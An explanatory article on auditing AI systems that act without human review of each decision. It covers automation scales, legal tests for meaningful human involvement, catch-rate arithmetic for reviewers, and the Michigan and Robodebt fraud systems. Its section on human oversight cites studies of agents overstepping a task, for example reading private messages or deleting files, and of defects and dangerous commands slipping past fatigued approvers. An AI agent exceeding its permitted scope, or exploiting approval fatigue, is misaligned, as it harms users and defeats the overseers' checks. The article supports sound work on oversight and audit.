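# Auditing AI systems that act without human review of each decision

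## What does it mean for an AI system to automate a function, and what is an audit?

In early 2017, the Brookings Institution published *Key public policy issues for cognitive computing systems*, a short list of questions. The first was how to audit such systems for safety, "particularly when used to automate functions rather than simply augment human actors". A system augments people, or provides decision support, when it gives information or a recommendation to someone who then decides. It automates a function when it does the job itself, as when software pays an invoice that no clerk has looked at. An audit is an examination of a stated claim against fixed criteria, using evidence, by someone other than the people who made the claim.

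The phrase "cognitive computing" was largely IBM's and has mostly dropped out of use. Brookings meant programs that search databases and free text, learn from examples supplied by experts, and present "hypotheses and solutions" to a person. Most people would now call these machine learning systems, or just AI. The description still fits a program that reads medical scans or scores loan applications. It fits a chatbot built on a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text) fairly well, although such models learn mostly from raw text and only partly from experts. It fits an AI agent badly, because an agent pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, such as sending email or making payments, whereas in the 2017 definition a human considers what the system proposes. The definition therefore described decision support, although the question was about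 cases where a human was no longer involved.

Brookings promised separate posts on its questions within weeks, but the one on auditing seems never to have appeared. Brookings' *Disrupting work and workers in the age of cognitive computing systems* dealt with jobs. Its *Learning from public sector experimentation with artificial intelligence* dealt with data and security, and ended with a call to open "the black box of AI" without explaining how.

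The article on jobs describes a case that is hard to classify as either automation or augmentation. Hong Kong's Immigration Department used software to sort visa, passport and residency applications into clearly approved, clearly denied and uncertain. A visa officer then reviewed the material and decided. The software seems to have augmented the officer's decision, but it sorted the applications without human help, and sorting is also a function.

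### Stages and levels of automation

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as "the independent accomplishment of a function by a device or system" in place of a human. Applying this definition requires deciding what counts as one function. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different level.

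For the choosing stage they used a ten-level scale that goes back to research on remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 just one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before acting. At level 7 it acts and then reports. At level 8 it reports only when someone asks, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

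For an audit, a system counts as automating a function if its output takes effect without a person reviewing that particular output first. On this scale, level 5 is decision support, provided that the person really looks, and everything from level 7 upwards is automation. Level 6 can be either, because a clerk may have reviewed the payment and let the time run out, or may have been at lunch, and the bank transfer looks the same in both cases.

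Here are three systems on the model, each in a typical form:

| Stage | Tool that flags suspicious X-rays | Agent that pays invoices | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Low: staff take the image and pass it to the tool | High: the agent reads the mailbox and looks up orders | High: sensors scan the road continuously |
| Analysing it | High: the tool scores each image for signs of disease | High: the agent matches the invoice to an order and a delivery | High: software identifies road users and predicts their movements |
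| Choosing | Low: a radiologist makes the diagnosis | High for small invoices; low for large ones, which a clerk decides | High: software picks the route, speed and manoeuvres |
| Acting | None: the radiologist writes the report | High: the agent sends the transfer | High: software steers and brakes |

The taxi is easy to classify. The X-ray tool is decision support as long as it only marks images, but a hospital may also let it reorder the radiologist's queue. The new order then takes effect without review, and a patient whose image got a low score waits longer. In that case the tool has automated triage, although the radiologist still makes the diagnosis. Whether the invoice agent counts as automating depends on the amount on the invoice. Asking whether a product is an automating system is therefore not very useful until someone has specified the function and the cases.

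Parasuraman and colleagues judged a design first by how it affects the performance of the people who remain, and second by its reliability and the consequences of a wrong action, rather than treating a higher level of automation as an improvement in itself. They put human performance first because automation changes human work as well as replacing it. A clerk who sees only the large invoices, for instance, may slowly lose a sense of what an ordinary one looks like.

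A recent scale for AI agents leaves out the stages and starts from what remains for the user to do. Feng and colleagues' *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names its five levels after the user's role:

- An operator directs all of the agent's actions.
- A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any point.
- A consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads.
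- An approver comes in only when the agent fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission.
- An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch, and has no other way to intervene.

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which classifies the risk of agents that a company builds for itself, adopts these levels and calls for stricter governance as autonomy rises.

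The invoice agent is at the approver level, which two sources describe differently. In the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, an approver gives approval in specified risk scenarios. In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, the agent needs its approver only when it meets a blocker that it cannot resolve alone. An auditor should notice the difference, because under the second description an agent that never got stuck would never consult its approver, however large the payment.

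### How far people already delegate

Most figures on delegation come from the companies that sell the models, and few measure whether anyone reviewed an output before it took effect. In November 2025, Anthropic, which develops Claude, classed 45% of conversations on its chat site as automated and 52% as augmented. The automated share had fallen four points since its previous report. By February 2026 the augmented share was 53%, according to the trade site PPC Land. So people had not been moving towards delegation in chat.

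In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automated when the user asks for a task with little or no further input, such as "translate this document." But the user may well read the translation before sending it anywhere, in which case the system only provided decision support.

The larger change is in which products people use. In the same index, the median chat conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median session that produced a blog post in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had one human prompt. Anthropic also found more autonomy in Claude Code sessions than in chats running on the same model. How much people delegate seems to depend more on the product than on the model, so an auditor who examined only the model would miss much of what determines how freely it acts.

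Permissions are closer to what an auditor wants to know. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that newer users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in. That is plausible, but whatever the agent did before an interruption took effect without review.

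The same study looked at nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a piece of code or sending a message) by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common on highly complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest ones (87%). These numbers are rough because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic could not see any review that took place later in a customer's own systems. They also date from late 2025 and early 2026.

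Since then the tasks have grown longer. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* estimates that by May 2026, 70.2% of users were giving its agent Codex at least one task that would take a person more than an hour. In June, the heaviest 1% of daily users within OpenAI regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day by running several agents at once.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the hours worked by interactive agents at the company outnumbered employees' hours 6 to 1. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical staff half the working week, and employees have started building tools to monitor the agents instead. As an AI developer, Anthropic is not a typical employer, but its *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, also found that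 the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI.

### The parts of an audit

Suppose a company wants an audit of its invoice agent. The company is the auditee, the organisation whose system the auditor examines, and it has to begin with a claim that evidence could disprove. It might claim that from January to June the agent paid only invoices that matched an approved order and a confirmed delivery, and left every invoice above €5,000 to a clerk. "The agent is safe" would be too vague to disprove. For a more complicated system, the claim breaks down into many smaller ones, and a safety case is the structured argument that connects them to the evidence.

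The parties set the criteria before anyone looks at the results. The criteria define what counts as a match and how many errors are tolerable, perhaps one wrong payment in 10,000 and none to a bank account that the company had not verified. The evidence could include the company's bank statements, the orders and delivery notes, a sample of payments that the auditor traces by hand, and some false invoices that the auditor plants in the mailbox. The auditor concludes that the claim holds, that it fails, or that the evidence does not settle it. This conclusion applies to the version of the agent and the period that the auditor examined. The auditor must be independent, which at a minimum means someone who neither built the agent nor made the claim.

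People often use "audit" for activities that lack some of these parts. An evaluation is a measurement. For example, the developer might run the agent on 1,000 old invoices and find that it handles 970 correctly. But no one has yet judged whether 97% is good enough, and the developer was testing its own agent. Monitoring means watching the live system continuously, for example by alerting the finance team when payments to new suppliers suddenly jump. It is meant to catch problems early, and it has no natural end point at which someone judges a claim. Certification is a formal decision by a recognised body that the agent, or the company running it, meets a published standard. It is usually based on an audit and adds a certificate that customers or insurers can rely on, often for a fixed period.

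In practice, an auditor will want the evaluation results and monitoring logs as evidence. The auditor may also audit the monitoring itself, by checking whether alerts went off when they should have and whether anyone responded to them.

### Where AI auditing came from

AI auditing takes its form from financial auditing, in which an outside accountant checks a company's published accounts against accounting rules and a sample of the underlying records, then signs an opinion. Research on discrimination provided a way to examine a decision-maker from the outside. Investigators sent landlords and employers pairs of applicants who were alike except for, say, their race, and compared the answers. The same method works on software. Brookings' *How can cognitive computing improve public services?*, which preceded the 2017 question, mentions two findings of this kind: Google's advertising showed high-paying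 jobs to men more than to women, and searches for distinctively African-American names were more likely to bring up arrest records. Brookings concluded that developers would have to open their systems to inspection, contrary to the practice of the time. Other researchers later proposed that companies audit their own systems at every stage of development, since outside auditors tend to arrive after the harm and may be unable to trace its cause.

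Auditing an AI system for safety requires more than discrimination audits or financial audits provide. The kind of discrimination a discrimination audit looks for is a pattern across many cases, so a tester who sees only inputs and outputs can find it in the averages. A financial audit mostly examines past transactions. A safety audit has to assess what a system will do if left running, including in situations it has rarely or never met, and one bad action can outweigh thousands of good ones. An agent that pays invoices could have an excellent record and still send the account's whole balance to a fraudster, and its average accuracy is a poor guide to the chance of that. Auditors also have nothing like accounting rules to define how safe is safe enough for each function an AI system might take over, so someone has to argue for the criteria before an auditor can apply them.

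## How can an auditor tell whether a person still makes the decision?

A system that waits for approval is decision support only if the person giving approval really considers the case. Companies tend to judge this by the system's design, reasoning that the manager decides because the software makes a recommendation and the manager clicks to approve it. *Recruitment rewired*, a 2026 study by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined that reasoning for software that scores job applicants. Its main finding was that many employers were probably leaving decisions to the software without realising it.

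The ICO contacted 37 employers during 2025, according to the *Introduction* to its study. It found them through web searches and case studies on vendors' websites, kept those whose privacy notices or careers pages suggested automated decisions, and chose a spread of sectors, vendors and hiring stages. Taking part was voluntary. Some employers met officials by video call, others answered by email, and some demonstrated the software. Most thought the rules on automated decisions were unlikely to apply to them. The ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 were likely to be making solely automated decisions about candidates.

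That is 43%, but it is weak evidence about employers in general, because the ICO had looked for companies that seemed to be automating. The ICO relied on documents, demonstrations and the employers' own accounts and did not examine what happened to applicants, so the study was not an audit.

The ICO's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who sees each candidate's answers and an overall score of red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, although a person clicked the button each time. One hiring round can therefore contain both human and automated decisions, and the automated ones are mostly rejections.

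One company in the ICO's *Key findings* receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 posts. Reading each for five minutes would take one person about 21 working weeks, and avoiding that work is a major reason for buying the software.

### Four legal tests

California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decisionmaking. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), a business substantially replaces human decisionmaking when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, review and analyse the output together with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

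An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially "facilitated" a decision. Critics of dropping that wording objected that companies could now escape the rules by adding a bare minimum of human involvement, as they said companies had done under New York City's law on hiring software. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) replied in *FSOR Appendix B*, its responses to public comments, that the rule is a "performance-based standard" and that businesses cannot exempt themselves by certification. It added that analysing an output includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it. The regulation sets no minimum time per case, but on the agency's reading, a reviewer without enough time does not count as human involvement.

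In the UK, since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) fills in what "meaningful" requires. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
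- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should check every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checked had no human involvement. Helping to design the system does not count as involvement either. The ICO also expects organisations to record how the person was involved, so an auditor can ask for these records. This guidance on automated decisions is still a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0*, published on 13 November 2026, lists the guidance as forthcoming.

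UK law now permits most solely automated decisions if the organisation applies safeguards, such as a right to contest the result. An employer that wrongly believes its system only supports a person's decision is therefore likely to omit those safeguards.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The EU's Court of Justice widened this restriction in its SCHUFA ruling on credit scores (C-634/21) of 7 December 2023. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), the ruling means that a credit bureau that only calculates a score may already be making the automated decision if its customer, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on that score. The bureau can no longer defend itself by saying that the bank decides. An auditor who follows this reasoning has to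 check how closely outcomes follow the score, as well as whether a person makes the final decision.

In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million under the EU rule for automatically suspending drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 over suspected fraud or low ratings. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the regulator's deputy chair, who said a human should have reviewed these decisions first. Uber said it would appeal.

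Under US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, software that gives recommendations to clinicians is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the software must be intended to let the clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends that developers state which inputs the software needs, describe in plain language how they built and validated it, and show the clinician what is missing or unexpected in the patient's data. The FDA regulates software that fails the test as a device, whether or not it automates anything.

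The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. Under the fourth criterion in the text of 29 January, the FDA still considers the level of automation and time pressure, and software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review its basis. The text supports the reading of two law firms. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) concluded that the FDA's concerns had largely moved from the third criterion to the fourth. *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, an article on the legal news site JD Supra, concluded instead that the FDA had walked back both factors.

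The FDA also kept its discussion of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other information shows it to be wrong. Cooley complains that the agency supports this with a single journal article from 2004. The bigger gap for an auditor, which Covington points out, is that the FDA has not settled when a decision is time-critical. In one of the FDA's examples, software that predicts a patient's risk of a cardiovascular event can escape the device rules, but not if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

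### One case under all four

Another of the FDA's examples is software that analyzes the records of patients with chronic low back pain and recommends either a spine surgeon or conservative treatment. At a hypothetical clinic, a doctor must confirm each recommendation. She reads the full file of every patient for whom the software recommends a surgeon. For the rest, she glances at a summary and clicks to confirm. California exempts much medical data from its privacy law, so the table applies each test as if the law it comes from covered the clinic.

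| Test | Patients whose file she reads | Patients she confirms at a glance |
|---|---|---|
| California | Human decision: she analyses the output and the file, and can change the result | Automated: she has the knowledge and the authority but does no analysis |
| UK | Human decision, if she also understands the software's limits | Automated, like the rejections of "red" job applicants |
| EU | Probably a human decision, but less clearly so if she almost always agrees | Automated: the outcome draws strongly on the recommendation |
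| FDA | No device rules, if the software shows the basis for its recommendation | The same |

The FDA's answer is the same in both columns because its test depends on what the software is intended to let doctors do. If the patients had acute back pain after an accident, the software would be a device even if the doctor read carefully. A clinic can cite the software's FDA status to show that its doctors could make the decision, but not to prove that they do.

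The test in the EU row is the hardest to apply. A doctor who reads every file and agrees with the system's recommendation 99 times in 100 is doing what the UK draft guidance requires, but a court could hold that she draws strongly on the recommendation. She might also agree so often simply because the software is good, and the pattern of outcomes would not show which explanation is right.

Many systems that an auditor might examine fall outside all four tests. Data protection law covers decisions about people, so it mostly doesn't apply to an agent that pays a company's invoices. The ICO also excludes fixed rules. In its *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*, software that rejects any applicant who answers "no" to a question about the right to work is not making a decision, because a person set the rule in advance. For a safety audit, the software still automates a function.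 If a fault recorded a "yes" as a "no", the software would reject the applicant without human review.

### What the auditor can measure

An auditor can find evidence of most of what the California and UK tests require of a reviewer. The simplest evidence is the time spent on each case. Logs often show when the reviewer opened a case and when they confirmed it, and the auditor can compare this with how long a competent colleague needs to read the same file. If the software doesn't record timings, the auditor can estimate them from staff rotas. If a proper reading takes four minutes, 2,000 cases need about 133 hours, so a department that assigned 30 hours to the job cannot have read most of them properly. Long times are weaker evidence of review, because a case may stay open while the reviewer does something else.

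Next, the auditor should examine what the reviewer's screen shows. It may show a score and an approve button while the evidence sits in another system. In that case, the auditor can check that system's access logs to see how often anyone opened the evidence. A reviewer who sees only the software's summary of a document cannot notice what the summary left out. The FDA's recommendations are a reasonable checklist here, even outside medicine. If reviewers record their own view before seeing the software's, the auditor also has an independent judgement to compare with it.

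Authority to override is harder to establish from documents, because a job description can grant it while the working arrangements discourage its use. For example, agreeing may take one click while overriding takes a form and a second signature, or staff may have a target for cases per hour. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the ICO wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system. An auditor can trace a few past overrides to see whether the outcome changed or a supervisor reversed the override. If the payment has already gone out or the driver has already lost access by the time the reviewer looks, an override comes too late to prevent that effect.

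Organisations often offer the override rate, the share of recommendations that the reviewer changes, as evidence that review works. The ICO's view in 2019 was that reviewers who routinely agree, and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed the output, may be making solely automated decisions. The second condition is essential, because a low rate alone is ambiguous. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer overrides by mistake. Then:

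override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The organisation's log shows only how often the reviewer overrides the software. Suppose a reviewer overrides 20 of 2,000 recommendations, a rate of 1%, and all 20 overrides are correct. The software may have made only those 20 errors, or it may have made 200, of which the reviewer missed 180. The log would be the same whether the system was excellent and the reviewer careful, or the review was close to a rubber stamp. A high override rate isn't evidence of careful review either, since the reviewer may be overriding good recommendations.

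### Planting wrong recommendations

To separate these explanations, the auditor has to measure *c* directly by inserting recommendations known to be wrong and counting how many the reviewer catches. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

If an auditor plants 100 errors and the reviewer catches 15, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 23% by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions. This interval is the range of true catch rates reasonably compatible with the result. Even 23% is far from catching every error, so the auditor doesn't need to plant more. If the reviewer had caught 85, the auditor might have needed more planted errors to show that the true rate was above, say, 80%.

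The result also changes how to interpret the 20 overrides. If all 20 corrected real errors, and the reviewer catches about 15% of errors, the software made roughly 133 errors in the 2,000 cases and about 113 got through. Given the interval for the catch rate, the number that got through could be anywhere from 66 to 195, and allowing for chance in the 20 itself would widen that range. The auditor should check the 20 overrides by hand, because they may have been the reviewer's mistakes. In that case, the software could still be excellent, and the planted errors would have shown only that the review adds nothing.

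This arithmetic works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. The auditor can draw them from mistakes the software has made before, and give the same cases to a second person who works without the recommendation. If that person gets 90 of the 100 right, a reviewer who examined the cases could have found the errors. If they get only 20 right, the first reviewer may have been conscientious but lacked the information or skill to do better. People often miss machine errors even when they try to catch them, so a low catch rate shows that the review is ineffective, but the auditor needs the timings and access logs to show that it was also a formality.

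Planting errors too often can also inflate the measured catch rate. If the software is normally wrong once in 500 cases and the auditor plants an error in every twentieth case, the reviewer may become more alert than usual. Spreading the planted errors over several months reduces this effect.

An overall catch rate can also hide the pattern that the ICO found. Suppose that 20 of the planted errors were wrong acceptances and 80 were wrong rejections, and that the reviewer caught 15 of the wrong acceptances and none of the wrong rejections. The overall rate is still 15%. The reviewer is a fair check on acceptances, but the software decides the rejections. With none of the 80 caught, the reviewer's true catch rate for wrong rejections is unlikely to be above about 4%. An auditor should therefore plant errors in both directions and report the catch rate for each separately.

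A reviewer will miss some of the errors that an auditor plants in live work. In the example above, 85 wrong recommendations would have gone through, and if they concerned real patients or applicants, the audit would have harmed people who never agreed to take part. The safest approach is to invent the cases, but invented files can look artificial, and a reviewer who recognises them will treat them differently. Copies of old cases with the names changed are more realistic, though the organisation needs a lawful basis for using the data.

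Altering the recommendation in a live case is justifiable only if something stops the wrong result from taking effect. The auditor could hold each altered case in a queue after the reviewer responds, restore the correct recommendation and have another person decide. The queue needs testing beforehand, because a fault would let the wrong result take effect. It also delays each altered case. An hour's delay may be acceptable for a job application but not for a patient with chest pain, so for urgent medical decisions the auditor should use a simulation and accept that people may behave differently in it. The organisation must also remove the altered cases from its statistics and from any data it uses to retrain the software.

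Secret tests of named employees can look like a trap to reviewers, and anyone who fears punishment for a missed error may start overriding recommendations indiscriminately, which raises both *c* and *f*. A catch rate of 15% is also often the fault of whoever set the workload, for example by giving one person 2,000 files and 30 hours to read them. It seems fairer to tell staff in advance that some cases will be tests, without saying which, and to report results for the group rather than for individuals.

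## What changes in an audit when nobody reviews each decision?

A reviewer removes errors by catching the software's mistakes, and adds some by overturning outputs that were correct. With *e* again as the software's error rate, *c* as the reviewer's catch rate and *f* as the share of correct outputs overturned, and if the reviewer puts every caught error right:

final error rate = *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*

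Suppose the invoice agent is wrong in 2% of cases (*e*), and a clerk who reviews every payment overturns 0.5% of the correct decisions (*f*). If the clerk catches 60% of the errors (*c*), the final error rate falls to about 1.3%. If the clerk catches only 15%, the rate rises to about 2.2%, which is worse than no review. Review reduces errors only if *c* is larger than (1 − *e*) × *f* ÷ *e*, which here is 24.5%.

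This threshold rises as the agent improves. If an update halves the agent's error rate to 1%, the clerk has to catch about half of the errors to remove as many as she adds. Below an error rate of about 0.5%, even a clerk who catches every error adds more than she removes. An auditor therefore has to recalculate after each update whether the review is still worthwhile, even if the clerk works exactly as before.

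The formula weights all errors equally, but the harm they do usually differs. Wrongly stopping a payment may delay a supplier's money by a few days, while paying a fraudster may lose the whole amount. Per 1,000 invoices, the clerk who catches 15% prevents 3 errors and creates 4.9. Her review still does more good than harm if a missed error is more than about 1.6 times as harmful as a wrongly stopped payment. The parties should agree on how to weight the errors before anyone sees the results.

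An audit of decision support must therefore measure both *c* and *f*. An automating system has no reviewer, so its final error rate is *e* unless some other safeguard catches mistakes. The auditor has to identify any such safeguard and find out how well it works.

### How good is the human filter?

Whether people improve on an AI system's decisions depends largely on which of the two is better at the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone where the AI was better, and 0.46 better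 than the person alone where the person was better.

One team in the sample used an AI that was right 73% of the time on two different tasks. People alone were right 55% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, and 69% with the AI. They were right 81% of the time at classifying pictures of birds, and 90% with the AI. Since *e* was the same in both tasks, the difference in results came from *c* and *f*. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. Showing people an explanation or a confidence score made no reliable difference.

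Experts also defer to wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. The researchers wrote the suggestions and presented them as AI advice, so these numbers measure trust in supposed AI advice rather than the quality of review in any hospital.

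People also let errors through for reasons other than inattention. In an experiment with 1,411 people in Italy and Germany, the European Commission (2025) found that professionals making hiring and lending decisions were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one programmed to be fair. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Reviewers with these priorities may notice what an auditor calls an error and not regard it as one.

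In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In 71 of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed, although the instructions included a warning that those checks were incomplete. Participants fixed 28 of the defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an auditor learns little by asking reviewers how sure they are. Time spent was a better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

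A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Better displays may not help much either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a set of three user studies, tested a screen that spelled out the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate.

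Few studies of people approving an agent's actions measure both *c* and *f*. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measures both. In one of its groups, 34 people without a software background allowed or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Eleven actions were necessary for the task, and seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task, so *c* was about 60%, and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, so *f* was about 6%.

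In that experiment, review cut the share of wrong actions from 39% to about 19%. If only 2% had been wrong, review with the same *c* and *f* would have raised that share to about 6.6%. Most of those errors would be needless refusals, which a user can often reverse, unlike the permanent deletion of a file. At the 2% rate, review would be worthwhile only if an unauthorised action did at least about five times as much harm as a needless refusal.

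A reviewer can raise *c* just by being more suspicious, but *f* then rises too. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends scoring both, using a measure from signal detection theory:

*d′* = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, and a higher *d′* means the reviewer is better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. For Yan's group, *d′* is about 1.8. Under this model, if reviewers with the same *d′* became permissive enough to overturn only 0.5% of correct actions, they would catch about 22% of the wrong ones. At the invoice agent's error rate of 2%, that catch rate is just below the break-even point.

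The lowest catch rate comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and Anthropic has a product to promote. In the study, 1,053 paid testers worked with the coding agent, and once in each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic gives no figure for *f*, and the testers were not risking their own code.

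*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls this decline approval fatigue and reports that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to cause it. A catch rate measured in ordinary work may therefore overstate how much reviewers would catch when attackers target the system.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most of this evidence comes from artificial checking tasks. It is hard to say which way that biases the results. Participants with nothing at stake may take less care than they would at work, but errors are also far more common in experiments than in most workplaces, which should keep participants alert.

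Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Green also disputes that frequent overrides are a good sign. American judges often override a risk score's recommendation to release a defendant, and several studies found that these overrides were harsher for Black defendants. *Man and machine* (2026) describes an experiment in which judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time. They were not simply approving every recommendation, but that independence does not guarantee a low *f*.

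Green would require agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that evidence for public approval. The experiments support this requirement better than they support the general conclusion, because people did improve results when they were better at the task than the AI or when errors were common. Whether review works therefore needs to be measured in each case.

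### Michigan's fraud system and Robodebt

Comparisons from real work are rare, but Michigan's unemployment agency unintentionally produced one. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used software called MiDAS to look for discrepancies between employers' records and benefit claims. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020). MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. It recorded intentional fraud if the claimant didn't answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, or if they ticked certain answers, even if they denied any intent. It then demanded repayment with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could later seize tax refunds and wages.

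The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for two groups:

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

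Many accounts give an error rate of 93% instead. That figure, from the Associated Press (2017), covers only the first 20,000 or so computer-only cases the agency reviewed. In most of the reversed cases, claimants had been overpaid but had not intended fraud, so a reversal doesn't mean that the claimant owed nothing.

Nobody assigned the cases at random, so the difference between the groups does not establish that human involvement halved the error rate. According to *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the second group involved contact with the claimant as well as staff. The first group therefore probably had a larger share of people who never received the questionnaire, and in that group failing to reply could by itself lead to a finding of fraud.

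The review also covered only cases that ended in a fraud finding, so it cannot show how many false accusations the investigators stopped. Suppose that 85% of accusations in both groups were false at the start, and that investigators never dropped a true one. They would have had to drop about 86% of the false accusations, some 62,000 cases, to bring the share down to 44%. That seems unlikely, because staff who decided cases applied the same logic trees as the software. Differences between the groups probably explain much of the gap.

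Labels showing which cases a person reviewed may be wrong. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against one claimant, Kristen Mendyk. But the system's log marked each change of status "batch", meaning an automatic step, and the changes took place within seconds. An auditor who wants to compare reviewed and unreviewed cases should first check the logs to see which cases people really reviewed.

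Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake on a larger scale, though there is no comparable pair of error rates for it. Welfare staff had long used mismatches with tax records as a reason to make enquiries, and sometimes contacted employers to resolve them. From 2016, software asked recipients to explain the mismatch themselves. If they did not, the software spread their annual income evenly over the year's fortnights and calculated a debt from the result. The calculation could be badly wrong for anyone with irregular work. The government conceded in 2019 that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt, and in 2021 a federal judge put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people.

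### What else disappears with the reviewer

Michigan had also averaged income over each quarter, so someone who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned about $460 every week, including the weeks of unemployment. A faulty rule, unlike a clerk's slip, affects every case to which it applies. This one accounted for 72% of the reversals in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on the cases that involved staff.

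Reviewers who miss most errors can still catch a repeated fault, and this helps if they report it to someone who can fix it. If a reviewer catches 15% of errors and each catch is independent of the others, the chance of missing the same fault 20 times in a row is 0.85²⁰, or about 4%. In Michigan the catches were not independent, because the staff were following the faulty rule themselves.

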